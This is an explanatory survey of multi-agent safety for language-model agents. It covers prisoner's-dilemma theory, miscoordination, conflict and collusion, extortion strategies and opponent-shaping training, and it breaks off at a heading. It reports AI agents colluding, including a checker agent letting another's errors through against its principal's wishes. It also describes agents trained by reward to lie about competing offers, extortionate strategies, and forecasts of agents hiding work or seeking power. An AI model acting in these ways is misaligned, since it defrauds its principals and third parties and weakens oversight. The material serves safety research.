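# Safety of agentic AI systems that learn to interact strategically with one another

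## Language-model agents, games and learning

Multi-agent safety is the branch of AI safety that deals with harms arising from how AI systems interact. Most current work concerns agents, which are large language models that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as using tools or sending messages. Agents write software, prove theorems and trade, and they increasingly encounter other agents in all of this work. An interaction is strategic when one agent's best action depends on what the others do. For example, a buyer's agent deciding how long to hold out for a discount has to predict what the seller's agent will do, and the seller's agent has to predict what the buyer's will do. Agents can get better at strategic interaction because developers train them or because they adjust while interacting. Both kinds of learning can produce behaviour that nobody saw when testing each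 model alone.

A language model by itself only produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that makes it an agent. One part turns the model's output into actions, another feeds the results back as text, and others supply tools and memory. Many agents work in a loop in which the model generates a plan, the software carries out one step, and the model receives the result and generates more text. "Memory" is often a way of managing the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. Words like "plan" and "reason" are shorthand here. Reid and colleagues point out that they describe outputs that would count as planning in a person, and don't imply a human-like mind.

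### How agents come to meet

The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal, and much depends on whether two agents have the same one.

Agents that share a principal usually interact as a team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the largest well-documented case, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set 1,000 agents to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The lead agent had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, and the 999 helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and to ask when a task was unclear. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine without internet access, and the agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. The team finished in 28.7 hours. Other teams have no lead. Reid and colleagues call one such arrangement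 a collaborative swarm, in which agents with different specialities talk freely and divide the work on a shared goal among themselves.

Agents with different principals may compete or negotiate with one another. For example, two competing shops may each let an agent set their prices, or a supplier's agent may negotiate with a customer's. Even if each agent serves its principal faithfully, the principals' interests will still conflict.

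Some agents interact only because they share a system. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose departments each install their own agents, for hiring, finance or computer support, and then discover that the agents draw on the same limited resources. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes shared codebases and markets as the places where such interactions will become more common. Its researchers found that current agents were good at using another agent as a tool, with a clear request and a clear reply, but had difficulty when they had to treat other agents as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy between them.

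Agents working toward the same goal can also exhaust a shared resource. Before Anthropic gave each agent its own machine, it ran teams of about 100 agents on a single shared machine, and more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processor capacity ran out.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory describes strategic interaction in terms of players, the actions open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

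| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, so does B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

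Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If one player switches to cooperation, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but both players may do better under another outcome.

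The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. More specifically, it is a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. In chess and two-player poker, by contrast, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy in such a two-player game guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does, so a developer can build a strong player without knowing whom it will face. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, stress that this guarantee disappears once interests overlap. How well a strategy does then depends on the partner.

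In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, players meet for many rounds and can respond to earlier moves, so steady cooperation can earn more than steady defection. Suppose B cooperates first and then copies A's previous move, a strategy known as tit for tat. Over ten rounds, A earns 30 points by always cooperating but 14 by always defecting (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine).

Cooperation also depends on how likely the players are to meet again. Let p be the probability that another round follows, and suppose B will cooperate until A defects once, then defect for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − p) to A on average, while defecting from the start is worth 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is worth at least as much when p is ½ or more, so under these payoffs the threat of punishment can then sustain cooperation. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. The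 theory does not by itself determine which equilibrium the players will reach, which is a reason to run experiments.

Real deployments have no payoff table, and an agent may lack information about the others' goals, how many there are, or whether it will meet them again. Matrix games like this one let researchers compare an agent's behaviour with a known best reply, but they remove most of that uncertainty.

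### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether the people responsible for them want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to act together well. For example, driving is safe when everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but deadly when drivers mix the two. Both conventions are Nash equilibria, so skill at finding equilibria does not help a driver guess which one an oncoming driver follows.

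Hammond and colleagues tested this in a small experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, following Indian practice. A second model described each traffic scene to them. The two specialised copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for a pair without the special training. The researchers deliberately gave the copies conflicting conventions, so the result doesn't estimate how often such failures will occur in practice. It shows that training each agent for its home setting can make the pair worse at coordinating.

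Hammond and colleagues define conflict more broadly and precisely than the ordinary sense of agents with incompatible goals harming one another or their surroundings. They count any outcome of a mixed-motive game in which some agent could do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection qualifies, since both players would get 3 instead of 1 by cooperating, and so do lawsuits, wars and overfished lakes. Their everyday example is an AI personal assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This helps the user a little, but if every user's assistant does it, nobody can find a table. People could always have done this by telephone, but it was too tedious to be worthwhile until agents could do it for them.

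Collusion is cooperation that harms others or that the agents' principals did not sanction. Two neighbouring petrol stations that keep their prices high at drivers' expense are colluding. If the owners arrange this over the telephone, the collusion is explicit. If each learns, without discussing it, that a price cut brings a price cut in return, the collusion is tacit. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will apply well to AI systems, which may exchange information in forms unlike human language and to which it can be hard to ascribe intent. AI collusion can also occur outside markets. An agent that checks another agent's work and lets its errors through, against the wishes of the principal who set up the check, fits the definition.

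The payoff table doesn't show whether cooperation is good or collusive. If A and B are the two petrol stations and "cooperate" means "keep the price high", the cell with 3 each is the cartel. The table leaves out the drivers, who pay the higher price. If an experiment scores agents only by how often they reach that cell, the same disposition will therefore count as a virtue in one setting and a danger in another.

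Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents become better at communicating and at predicting one another. In conflict and collusion, however, the agents' own objectives work against the desired outcome, so greater skill may make the results worse.

### Where strategic behaviour comes from

Language models first learn strategic behaviour from human writing. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word in vast quantities of text, including negotiations, histories of wars, accounts of price-fixing trials and many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. The model can thus produce a threat, a compromise or tit for tat before anyone has trained it to win anything. It may also pick up human habits. Hammond and colleagues mention vengefulness and a bias towards seeing every dealing as win-or-lose, and suggest changing the training data to reduce them. An agent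 that plays a famous game well may be repeating what it read about that game, and experimenters can test for this by changing the game's story and payoffs.

Models that improve at general tasks do not seem to improve automatically at social ones. In *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 41 open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. Between the first and third generations of Qwen, the scores of models with about 8 billion parameters rose from 23% to 64% on tasks such as mathematics and coding, but only from 44% to 55% on questions about other people's beliefs and emotions. On a test of joint planning, models of about that size in both families mostly scored between 20% and 35%. All of these tests used questions with set answers rather than live interaction, and the newest models dated from 2025. The work of Anthropic's theorem-proving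 team suggests that coordination towards a shared goal has since improved a good deal, but it is weaker evidence about dealings with rivals, because the helpers had none.

The second source is reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights hold a policy, π(a | h), which gives the probability that the agent takes action a after history h, what it has seen so far. The agent attempts a task, and a program, a person or another model gives the result a score, called the reward.

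Saving ten dollars is a good result against a stubborn seller but a poor one against a desperate seller, so training methods use the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the agent's expected result in that situation. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, estimates the expected result by running the same task several times and taking the average. If an agent haggles four times with the same seller and saves 2, 4, 4 and 6 dollars, the average is 4 and the advantages are −2, 0, 0 and +2. The method usually also divides these by the group's standard deviation, here about 1.41, to keep the size of the updates steady. The update then shifts the weights to make the actions in the fourth attempt more probable and those in the first less probable. Over many tasks, these small shifts change the policy, which every copy of the model shares.

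That arithmetic does not depend on how the agent saved the 6 dollars. If the agent lied about having a competing offer, the update makes such lies more likely, along with everything else it did in that attempt, unless the reward penalizes lying. The comparison also assumes that the agent faced the same seller in all four attempts. If the seller is a learning agent too, the expected result keeps changing, and an action that worked well last week may be a mistake this week. An agent may even begin to choose actions that influence how the other agent learns, as well as what it does now. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

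The third source is in-context adaptation, in which the agent's behaviour changes during an interaction because of what it has read or seen, while its weights stay the same. A model's output depends on the text in front of it, and each round adds text, so the same policy produces different actions in round twenty than in round one. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 agents ran firms that chose how much to produce, in a market where higher total output means lower prices. They did not know who the competitor was, how much it invested or what its costs were, but they saw market feedback, and their prompt told them to infer the opponent's strategy and adjust. Against simple programmed rivals, they arrived at the Nash equilibrium choice. Against each other, without any retraining, they held output down and usually earned more than equilibrium profits. The experiment shows that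 the model can adapt in this way when prompted to adjust strategically, but not how readily it would do so unasked.

Adaptation of this kind would normally vanish when the conversation ends, but written memory lets it last. An agent that saves the note "this supplier always gives way on the third request" will act on it next week, and so will any other agent that reads it. In Anthropic's 1,000-agent team, the database was a written memory that all the agents could read. However, Reid and colleagues report that agents in long interactions may lose earlier instructions or drift from their assigned roles as the context window fills.

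The difference between the second and third sources matters for safety testing. A laboratory can test a set of weights before release and know that users will get the same weights, but it cannot test every history the model will be given or every note other agents will leave. Researchers can partly separate the sources. If they delete the history and the behaviour disappears, adaptation produced it. If the behaviour appears only in the version of the model after reinforcement learning, that training produced it. Many studies of commercial models cannot make the second comparison because the developer releases only the finished model.

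### What laboratories have disclosed about multi-agent training

Outsiders know little about whether the leading developers train agents together. Hu and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the standard training process was still built around a single agent. Their reason was that the usual methods need a stable signal of what counts as a good answer, but the quality of an interaction depends on who the partner is and what the partner wants. In mid-2026, safety researchers still described language-model agents as untrained for strategic dealings with competitors or adversaries.

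Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) reports one kind of multi-agent training as publicly established. In subagent training, a model learns to carry out tasks assigned by a coordinating model. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that this training played an important part in making its agents defer to other agents. He thinks Anthropic probably does something similar, but treats that as unconfirmed. The piece also mentions a training component meant to make Claude resistant to adversarial agents, which Anthropic left out of Claude Opus 4.8. So at least one laboratory has trained a model with hostile agents in mind, though Anderson's account does not make clear whether that training involved live opponents.

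Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Agents* sought people to improve the software around agents, build tests and fine-tune models, with coordination among groups of agents as one aim. *Staff+ Research Scientist, Multi-Agent*, which appears to be a later version of the same advertisement, describes training Claude to work within large groups as a new area of reinforcement learning. Its listed projects include environments to "train groups of Claudes how to solve problems together efficiently". These advertisements are evidence of what Anthropic wants to do next, but they do not establish how it trained any model now on sale, and the project described is about teamwork rather than rivalry. The Fermat experiment of November 2026 does not establish whether joint training was responsible for the coordination either, because a team can also coordinate well when a strong model has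 a sensible database and clear instructions.

Anderson expects multi-agent training to become more common and more complex because laboratories want agents for increasingly large tasks. In his view, rewarding a whole team for its joint result could make agents defer more to the group, which would increase the risk of collusion. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution would encourage agents to claim credit for others' work or to hide their own so that others cannot claim it. Training on competitive tasks could lead agents to exploit rivals and seek power over them. These are mostly predictions, and outsiders will find them hard to check while developers do not disclose which rewards they use.

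## What theory predicts when several agents learn at once

Anderson's forecasts about team rewards and competitive training are hard to check on commercial models, but similar questions have exact answers in simple games. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) identifies two difficulties when agents learn separately alongside each other. Each agent's environment keeps changing, because it includes the other agents, which are also learning. A game may also have several equilibria, and agents that each pursue their own reward often end up at one that is bad for all of them.

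### A learning opponent is a moving target

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed rules. If player A takes action a in situation s, some fixed probability governs whether situation s′ comes next, and A can estimate it from experience. When B acts too, that probability becomes

Σ_b π_B(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

Here P stands for the rules of the game, π_B is B's policy, and the sum runs over every action b that B might take. P stays the same throughout training, but each update to B changes π_B and therefore the consequences of A's actions. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

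An opponent can react to A while following a fixed rule. Tit for tat, for example, always copies A's last move, so if A counts last round's moves as part of the situation, the environment is fixed and standard methods work. The same is true in principle of a language-model agent with frozen weights, however much its behaviour shifts during a conversation. In practice, the situation would then include everything in that agent's context window and any notes it has saved, which is far too much for A to explore.

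In naive multi-agent learning, each agent trains on its own reward and treats the others as a fixed part of the environment, although they are learning too. As a result, learning may never settle. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and A wins a point from B if the coins match and loses one if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds. If B shows heads slightly more than half the time, A does better by shifting towards heads. B then does better by shifting towards tails, which gives A a reason to do the same, and the cycle continues. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained naive learners on a repeated version of this game and found that their strategies did not converge.

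### The drift to defection

In the prisoner's dilemma naive learning usually does settle, but on mutual defection. Suppose neither player takes any account of history, A cooperates with probability x, and B cooperates with probability q. Weighting the four cells of the payoff table (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when one player defects on a cooperator) by their probabilities gives A's expected payoff:

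3xq + 0·x(1 − q) + 5(1 − x)q + 1·(1 − x)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − x − xq.

If A slightly raises its probability of cooperating, x, while B's probability, q, stays fixed, A's payoff changes at the rate −1 − q. The rate is −1 if B always defects and −2 if B always cooperates. Because the rate is negative whatever B does, a method that moves x toward higher payoff will always lower x. The game is symmetrical, so q falls too. A neural network stores x indirectly, in its weights, which slows the change when x is near 0 or 1 but leaves its direction the same.

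Suppose both players start at ½, where each expects 2.25 points. At that point, A's expected points change with x at a rate of −1.5, so a step of size 0.1 lowers x to 0.35. If B had stayed at ½, A would now expect 2.475 points. But B has made the same adjustment, and with both at 0.35, each expects only about 1.93. Each update would have helped the player who made it if the other had not changed, but together they left both players worse off. Further steps lower both players' expected points towards 1.

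Naive learning treats q as fixed, so A's update has no term for influencing q, even though q has the larger effect on A's payoff. That payoff rises with q at the rate 4 − x, which is at least 3, while changing x directly can gain A at most 2 per unit.

The drift would reverse if both agents received the sum of the two payoffs, 2 + 3x + 3q − 2xq. Raising x increases that sum at the rate 3 − 2q, which is always positive, so both learn to cooperate. This works well if a developer's agents will only ever meet each other, but it leaves them unprepared for outsiders. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, trained small neural networks on summed rewards in a bargaining game, where two agents claim shares of items that they value differently. The networks did well with copies of themselves, but they never learned to retaliate, and agents trained on their own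 rewards exploited them.

### What repetition changes

The calculation above was for agents with no memory of earlier rounds. If B plays tit for tat, it will respond to A's defection in this round by defecting in the next, and whether that matters to A depends on how much A values future payoffs. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It has the same mathematical effect as the probability that another round will follow, so a low γ can mean either an impatient player or a relationship that may end soon.

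Tit for tat responds only to A's last move, so A has just three plans worth comparing:

| A's plan | A's payoffs by round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/(1 − γ) |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 − γ²) |

Steady cooperation is a best response to tit for tat when the discount factor γ is at least ⅔. Cooperating is at least as good as always defecting when γ is ½ or more, the same threshold as against a player who never forgives. But because tit for tat forgives, alternating can be better than both, and cooperating matches it only when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, or γ ≥ ⅔. At γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5, always defecting 6.5 and alternating 7.8, so alternating is best. At γ = 0.8, the values are 15, 9 and 13.9, so cooperating is best.

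Reciprocity can also lead a naive learner to cooperate. Suppose A cooperates with probability u after B defects and u + r after B cooperates, so r measures how strongly A reciprocates. If B cooperates with a constant probability q, B's long-run average payoff changes with q at the rate 4r − 1 − u − 2rq. When r = 0, this is the same downward pull as before. Against tit for tat, where u = 0 and r = 1, the rate is 3 − 2q, which is always positive, so B learns to cooperate without knowing what A is doing.

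But one of the agents has to be reciprocating already. Two untrained networks start with r near zero, and both usually learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. Foerster and colleagues gave their agents memory of the previous round, which made tit for tat possible, and trained 50 pairs of naive learners on payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The pairs ended with an average payoff of −1.98 a round. This tendency to defect is strong, but it has exceptions. Duque and colleagues cite 2023 work by Bertrand and others in which agents using a simple learning method called Q-learning started with optimistic estimates, trained against themselves, and found a cooperative strategy called Pavlov.

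When two players both use tit for tat, a single mistaken defection sets off retaliation, as *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* points out. The players then alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 each, until another mistake either restores cooperation or locks them into mutual defection. Over a very long run, with any small error rate, they spend equal time in all four combinations of cooperation and defection and average 2.25. Agents that misread a message or lose part of a record will make such errors, so a somewhat more forgiving rule may do better in practice.

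If both players know which round is the last, they both defect in it because there is no future cooperation to protect. Cooperating in the second-last round is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But this argument assumes that both players are certain of each other's payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that a little doubt about those payoffs is enough to allow cooperation again in a long but finite game.

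### The folk theorem and cartels

Tit for tat is one of infinitely many ways to sustain something better than mutual defection. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any division of payoffs that the rules allow can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. Patient players can therefore sustain any long-run mixture of the four outcomes that gives both of them more than 1, by returning to mutual defection if either departs from it.

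Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose B cooperates in every round while A cooperates twice and then defects once, over and over. A averages 3.67 per round and B averages 2. If A would respond to any defection by B with permanent defection, leaving B with a payoff of 1 per round, a patient B does best to keep cooperating.

The theorem also applies to the two petrol stations, where a station that matches its neighbour's price cuts is playing tit for tat. The same inequality that makes cooperation stable between two trading partners makes the cartel stable. An agent that is patient, remembers what others did and reciprocates can sustain both. Changing the agent's strategy alone cannot remove its capacity to collude without also removing its capacity to cooperate, so a safeguard needs information about who else the arrangement affects.

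Economists have long debated how much the folk theorem explains. Farrell, in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, observes that the standard framework covers how firms keep to a common understanding and enforce it, but assumes that they have already reached one. He adds that deliberate threats of punishment need careful coordination, but strategies that nobody adopted as punishment may not. This matters for learning agents because a habit of matching price cuts, if training happens to produce one, can keep prices up without any agent having proposed it. The folk theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce such a habit, so researchers have to estimate it from pricing experiments.

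### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a simple strategy can force an unfair share out of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which researchers had assumed for decades was impossible. Each of their strategies depends only on the previous round and consists of four numbers, the probabilities that the player cooperates after each possible outcome of that round.

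One of these strategies lets A fix B's average score. Suppose A cooperates with probability ⅔ after mutual cooperation, 0 after only B defected, ⅔ after only A defected, and ⅓ after mutual defection. If B always cooperates, A cooperates two-thirds of the time and B averages 2. If B always defects, A cooperates a quarter of the time and B still averages 2. B's long-run average is the same whatever strategy it uses. A can choose any target between 1 and 3, and Press and Dyson note that by changing the target slowly, A could reward B for any feature of B's last 1,000 moves, in effect training B.

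The extortion strategies instead tie the two scores together. With an extortion factor of 3, A's score exceeds 1 by three times as much as B's does. The four probabilities are 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, in the same order as before. If B always defects, both players score 1. If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, which gives B 1.91 and A 3.73. Full cooperation is B's best option, though it gives B far less than the 3 points each player would get from mutual cooperation, and gives A more. Tit for tat belongs to the same mathematical family, with a factor of 1.

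A naive learner is the ideal victim of extortion because it adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering why the score changes. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the learner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to its opponent's 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this must always happen. Remembering more rounds does not help the victim. Understanding that the opponent could change its strategy might help, since the victim could then refuse to cooperate, at a cost to both, in the hope of a better offer. But refusal achieves nothing if the opponent has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it.

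When an agent that keeps learning from its interactions meets one with a fixed policy, the learner is the one at risk, even though it seems more capable. The fixed policy works as a commitment, and the learner adapts to it.

Extortion does badly in a population of extortionists. When two players each insist on three times the other's surplus, both can only score 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) found that extortion strategies are not stable when strategies compete and reproduce over generations. Extortionists could survive if they recognised their own kind and treated each other better, but only until opposing strategies evolved to defeat that recognition. Extortion is therefore mainly a danger where a few extortionists face many compliant learners.

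### Opponent shaping

If naive learners respond so predictably, an agent can take their responses into account while it trains. Foerster and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Write θ_A and θ_B for the two agents' weights and V_A and V_B for the total rewards they expect. A naive learner changes θ_A to increase V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA learner instead increases

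V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), where Δθ_B = η · ∂V_B/∂θ_B.

Δθ_B is the step that a naive B would take next, and η is the size of that step. A therefore optimises its result against the opponent B is about to become. The important part is that Δθ_B itself depends on θ_A. When A calculates how to change its weights, it includes the effect of the change on what B will learn. To a first approximation this adds one term to the naive update:

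η · (∂V_A/∂θ_B) · (∂²V_B/∂θ_A ∂θ_B).

The first factor after η measures how much A gains when B's weights change. The second measures how A's weights alter the direction in which B learns.

The term can favour defection or cooperation, depending on the game. In the game without memory, the first factor is 4 − x, and the second is −1 because the more A cooperates, the more B gains by defecting. LOLA would therefore push A towards defection faster than naive learning does. With memory, A can instead change r, its degree of reciprocity. Raising r shifts B's learning towards cooperation by 4 − 2q, which is always positive, and A benefits when B cooperates. A purely selfish learner therefore learns that reciprocating is in its interest.

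In experiments with exact calculations, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round in the game where naive pairs had averaged −1.98, and mostly played tit for tat. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive one, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, but the agent that did the shaping gained more. Two LOLA agents did better still, at −1.04 each. When one agent also anticipated that its opponent was using LOLA, both scores fell slightly. The researchers tested only rivals that learn by small steps, and they expected that an adversary using a broader search could exploit LOLA.

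These results assumed that A could read B's weights, which a competitor would keep secret. Foerster and colleagues therefore also had agents estimate each other's policies from observed behaviour. They used the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid and each loses points when the other picks up a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to the weights and about 60% when they had to estimate policies. Naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) presents a later variant that aims to make the outcome independent of how a policy's weights encode its behaviour.

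Computation is the main obstacle to using LOLA with large models. The second factor in LOLA's extra term relates every weight of A to every weight of B, which makes 64 quintillion pairs for two models with 8 billion weights each. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, call the method impractical for language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of weights. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, add that LOLA requires knowing the opponent's learning rule, depends on very noisy estimates and accounts for only the opponent's next update.

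A second family of methods avoids these calculations. The shaping agent plays many episodes against an opponent that updates between them, then trains on its total reward over the whole sequence. It learns by trial and error which behaviour changes the opponent in ways that increase this total, even if the benefit comes several updates later. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models under the name ShapeLLM.

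### The Advantage Alignment update

Duque and colleagues found a cheaper way to do what LOLA does, one that changes only the advantage in an ordinary training update. Advantage Alignment makes two assumptions about the opponent: that it learns to maximise its own return, and that it chooses an action more often the more return it expects from it. From these they derived a replacement for A's advantage in round t:

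Adv*_A(t) = Adv_A(t) + β · γ · [ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · Adv_A(k) ] · Adv_B(t).

Adv_A(t) is the usual advantage, and it is the only term left if β is zero. The bracket adds up A's advantages in earlier rounds, with less weight on older ones, so it measures whether recent rounds have gone better or worse for A than expected. Adv_B(t) measures how good the current round's actions are for B. β represents how strongly B's choices respond to the returns B expects, though in practice researchers set it by hand as the weight on the extra term.

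The formula multiplies the past by the present because of how B learns. Suppose B did something two rounds ago that helped A. If A now acts in a way that benefits B, B's earlier move has led to a better outcome for B, so training will make B more likely to repeat it, which helps A again. If B's earlier move harmed A, benefiting B now would reinforce the harmful move. So A should benefit B when the bracket is positive and hurt B when it is negative, only to influence what B learns and not out of concern for B's welfare.

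With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a single past round, the weight on the extra term is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Suppose defecting now has an advantage of +1 for A and −2 for B, and cooperating has an advantage of −1 for A and +2 for B.

| A's past advantage | A's action now | Calculation | Modified advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Defect | 1 + 0.81 × 1 × (−2) | −0.62 |
| −1 | Defect | 1 + 0.81 × (−1) × (−2) | +2.62 |
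| +1 | Cooperate | −1 + 0.81 × 1 × 2 | +0.62 |
| −1 | Cooperate | −1 + 0.81 × (−1) × 2 | −2.62 |

An ordinary update would reinforce defection in the first two rows, because the advantage to A is +1 in both. With the extra term, training discourages defection after a good past round and reinforces it more than twice as strongly after a bad one. Over many games, this produces an agent that cooperates with cooperators and retaliates against defectors. But the outcome depends on β. At β = 0.5, the first row comes to +0.19, so training still reinforces defection after a good past round.

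Duque and colleagues tested the method on small networks. In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents behaved much like tit for tat. In the bargaining game, they cooperated with each other and, unlike the agents trained on summed rewards, resisted a player that always defected. Piche and colleagues have since applied the update to language models in two-player games.

Training requires B's advantages as well as A's, so whoever runs it has to know both agents' rewards. That is easy for one laboratory training its own models against each other, but not for two competing firms. Piche and colleagues point out that after training, the agent acts only on what it observes and doesn't need the other agents' rewards. A laboratory could therefore teach reciprocity in private and release a model that uses it with unfamiliar agents.

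### Limits of the theory

Because repeated games have so many equilibria, the theory is hard to refute and hard to use for prediction. Rasmusen (1992) showed that almost any behavior observed over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with some equilibrium. Two agents that have kept to a price for a month could be following many different strategies, and those strategies may differ completely in how they would treat a newcomer or respond to a mistake. Developers also have no safe default strategy to build in. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well across diverse conditions.

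Opponent shaping improves the odds of reaching a good equilibrium but does not remove the bad ones. Duque and colleagues proved that their update preserves every Nash equilibrium, because at an equilibrium every action a player actually uses has an advantage of zero, which makes the extra term zero too. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the update does not move agents that have already settled there. An agent's behavior at the start of training therefore matters a great deal. Language models differ here from the randomly initialized networks that the theory usually considers, because their training data includes writing about reciprocity and their developers have trained them to be helpful. We cannot tell from the drift calculation alone whether that head start survives training on selfish rewards.

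The learners in these models are also much simpler than deployed agents. LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false whenever the opponent uses LOLA too, and Weis and colleagues criticise the whole approach for such rigid and sometimes inconsistent assumptions. A commercial model's weights change when its developer retrains it on data from many conversations. If B's developer trains on dealings with 1,000 partners, roughly a thousandth of what B learns comes from A's conduct, so A gains little by shaping B's weights. Within one conversation, however, B adapts in context to A alone. Weis and colleagues argue that this kind of adaptation makes agents open to extortion, and that the pressure they put on each other can lead them to cooperate.

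Most of the results concern two players, but the threshold for cooperation depends on the number of players. Suppose n sellers share a monopoly profit equally, and any one of them can take all of it for a single round by undercutting, after which a price war leaves nobody any profit. Keeping the price up is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is ½ for two sellers, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Having more players therefore makes tacit collusion harder to sustain, which is good for customers, but it also makes restraint over a shared resource harder to sustain.

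With more players, retaliation also becomes harder to direct at the one who caused the harm. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the Advantage Alignment formula for more than two players, in which the single extra term becomes a sum over all the other players. Every term in that sum contains the same record of how the agent itself has fared, which doesn't distinguish the player who caused a loss from the rest. One cheat among ten partners can therefore push the update towards harming all ten. The method can still work in groups of moderate size. Duque and colleagues trained agents for a game in which seven players harvest apples that stop growing back if they pick too many. Their best agent out of ten training runs scored 1.63 on a scale where the strongest alternative scored 0.94, even though two of the seven players were exploiters. Seven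 is still far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of agents that may share a market or a computer system, where an agent may never meet the same partner twice.

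## Why safe agents need not make a safe group

The players in these games are selfish, so developers might hope to avoid the theory's bad outcomes by building agents that defer to people. They mostly test for this deference one agent at a time. Anderson found very few multi-agent tests in the safety documents that laboratories publish with their models. Testing each agent alone is enough only if a group of safe agents is also safe, and Anderson argues that such groups often aren't. A group may lack a safety property that every member has, or have a dangerous capability that no member has.

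Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) go further in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, hypothesising that even perfect alignment of each model cannot prevent failure when feedback and collective incentives dominate behaviour. They describe their framework as preliminary and had not yet tested it. Their conclusion also follows largely from its condition, because if the interaction dominates behaviour, the members' own dispositions hardly matter.

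### Corrigible agents that stop waiting

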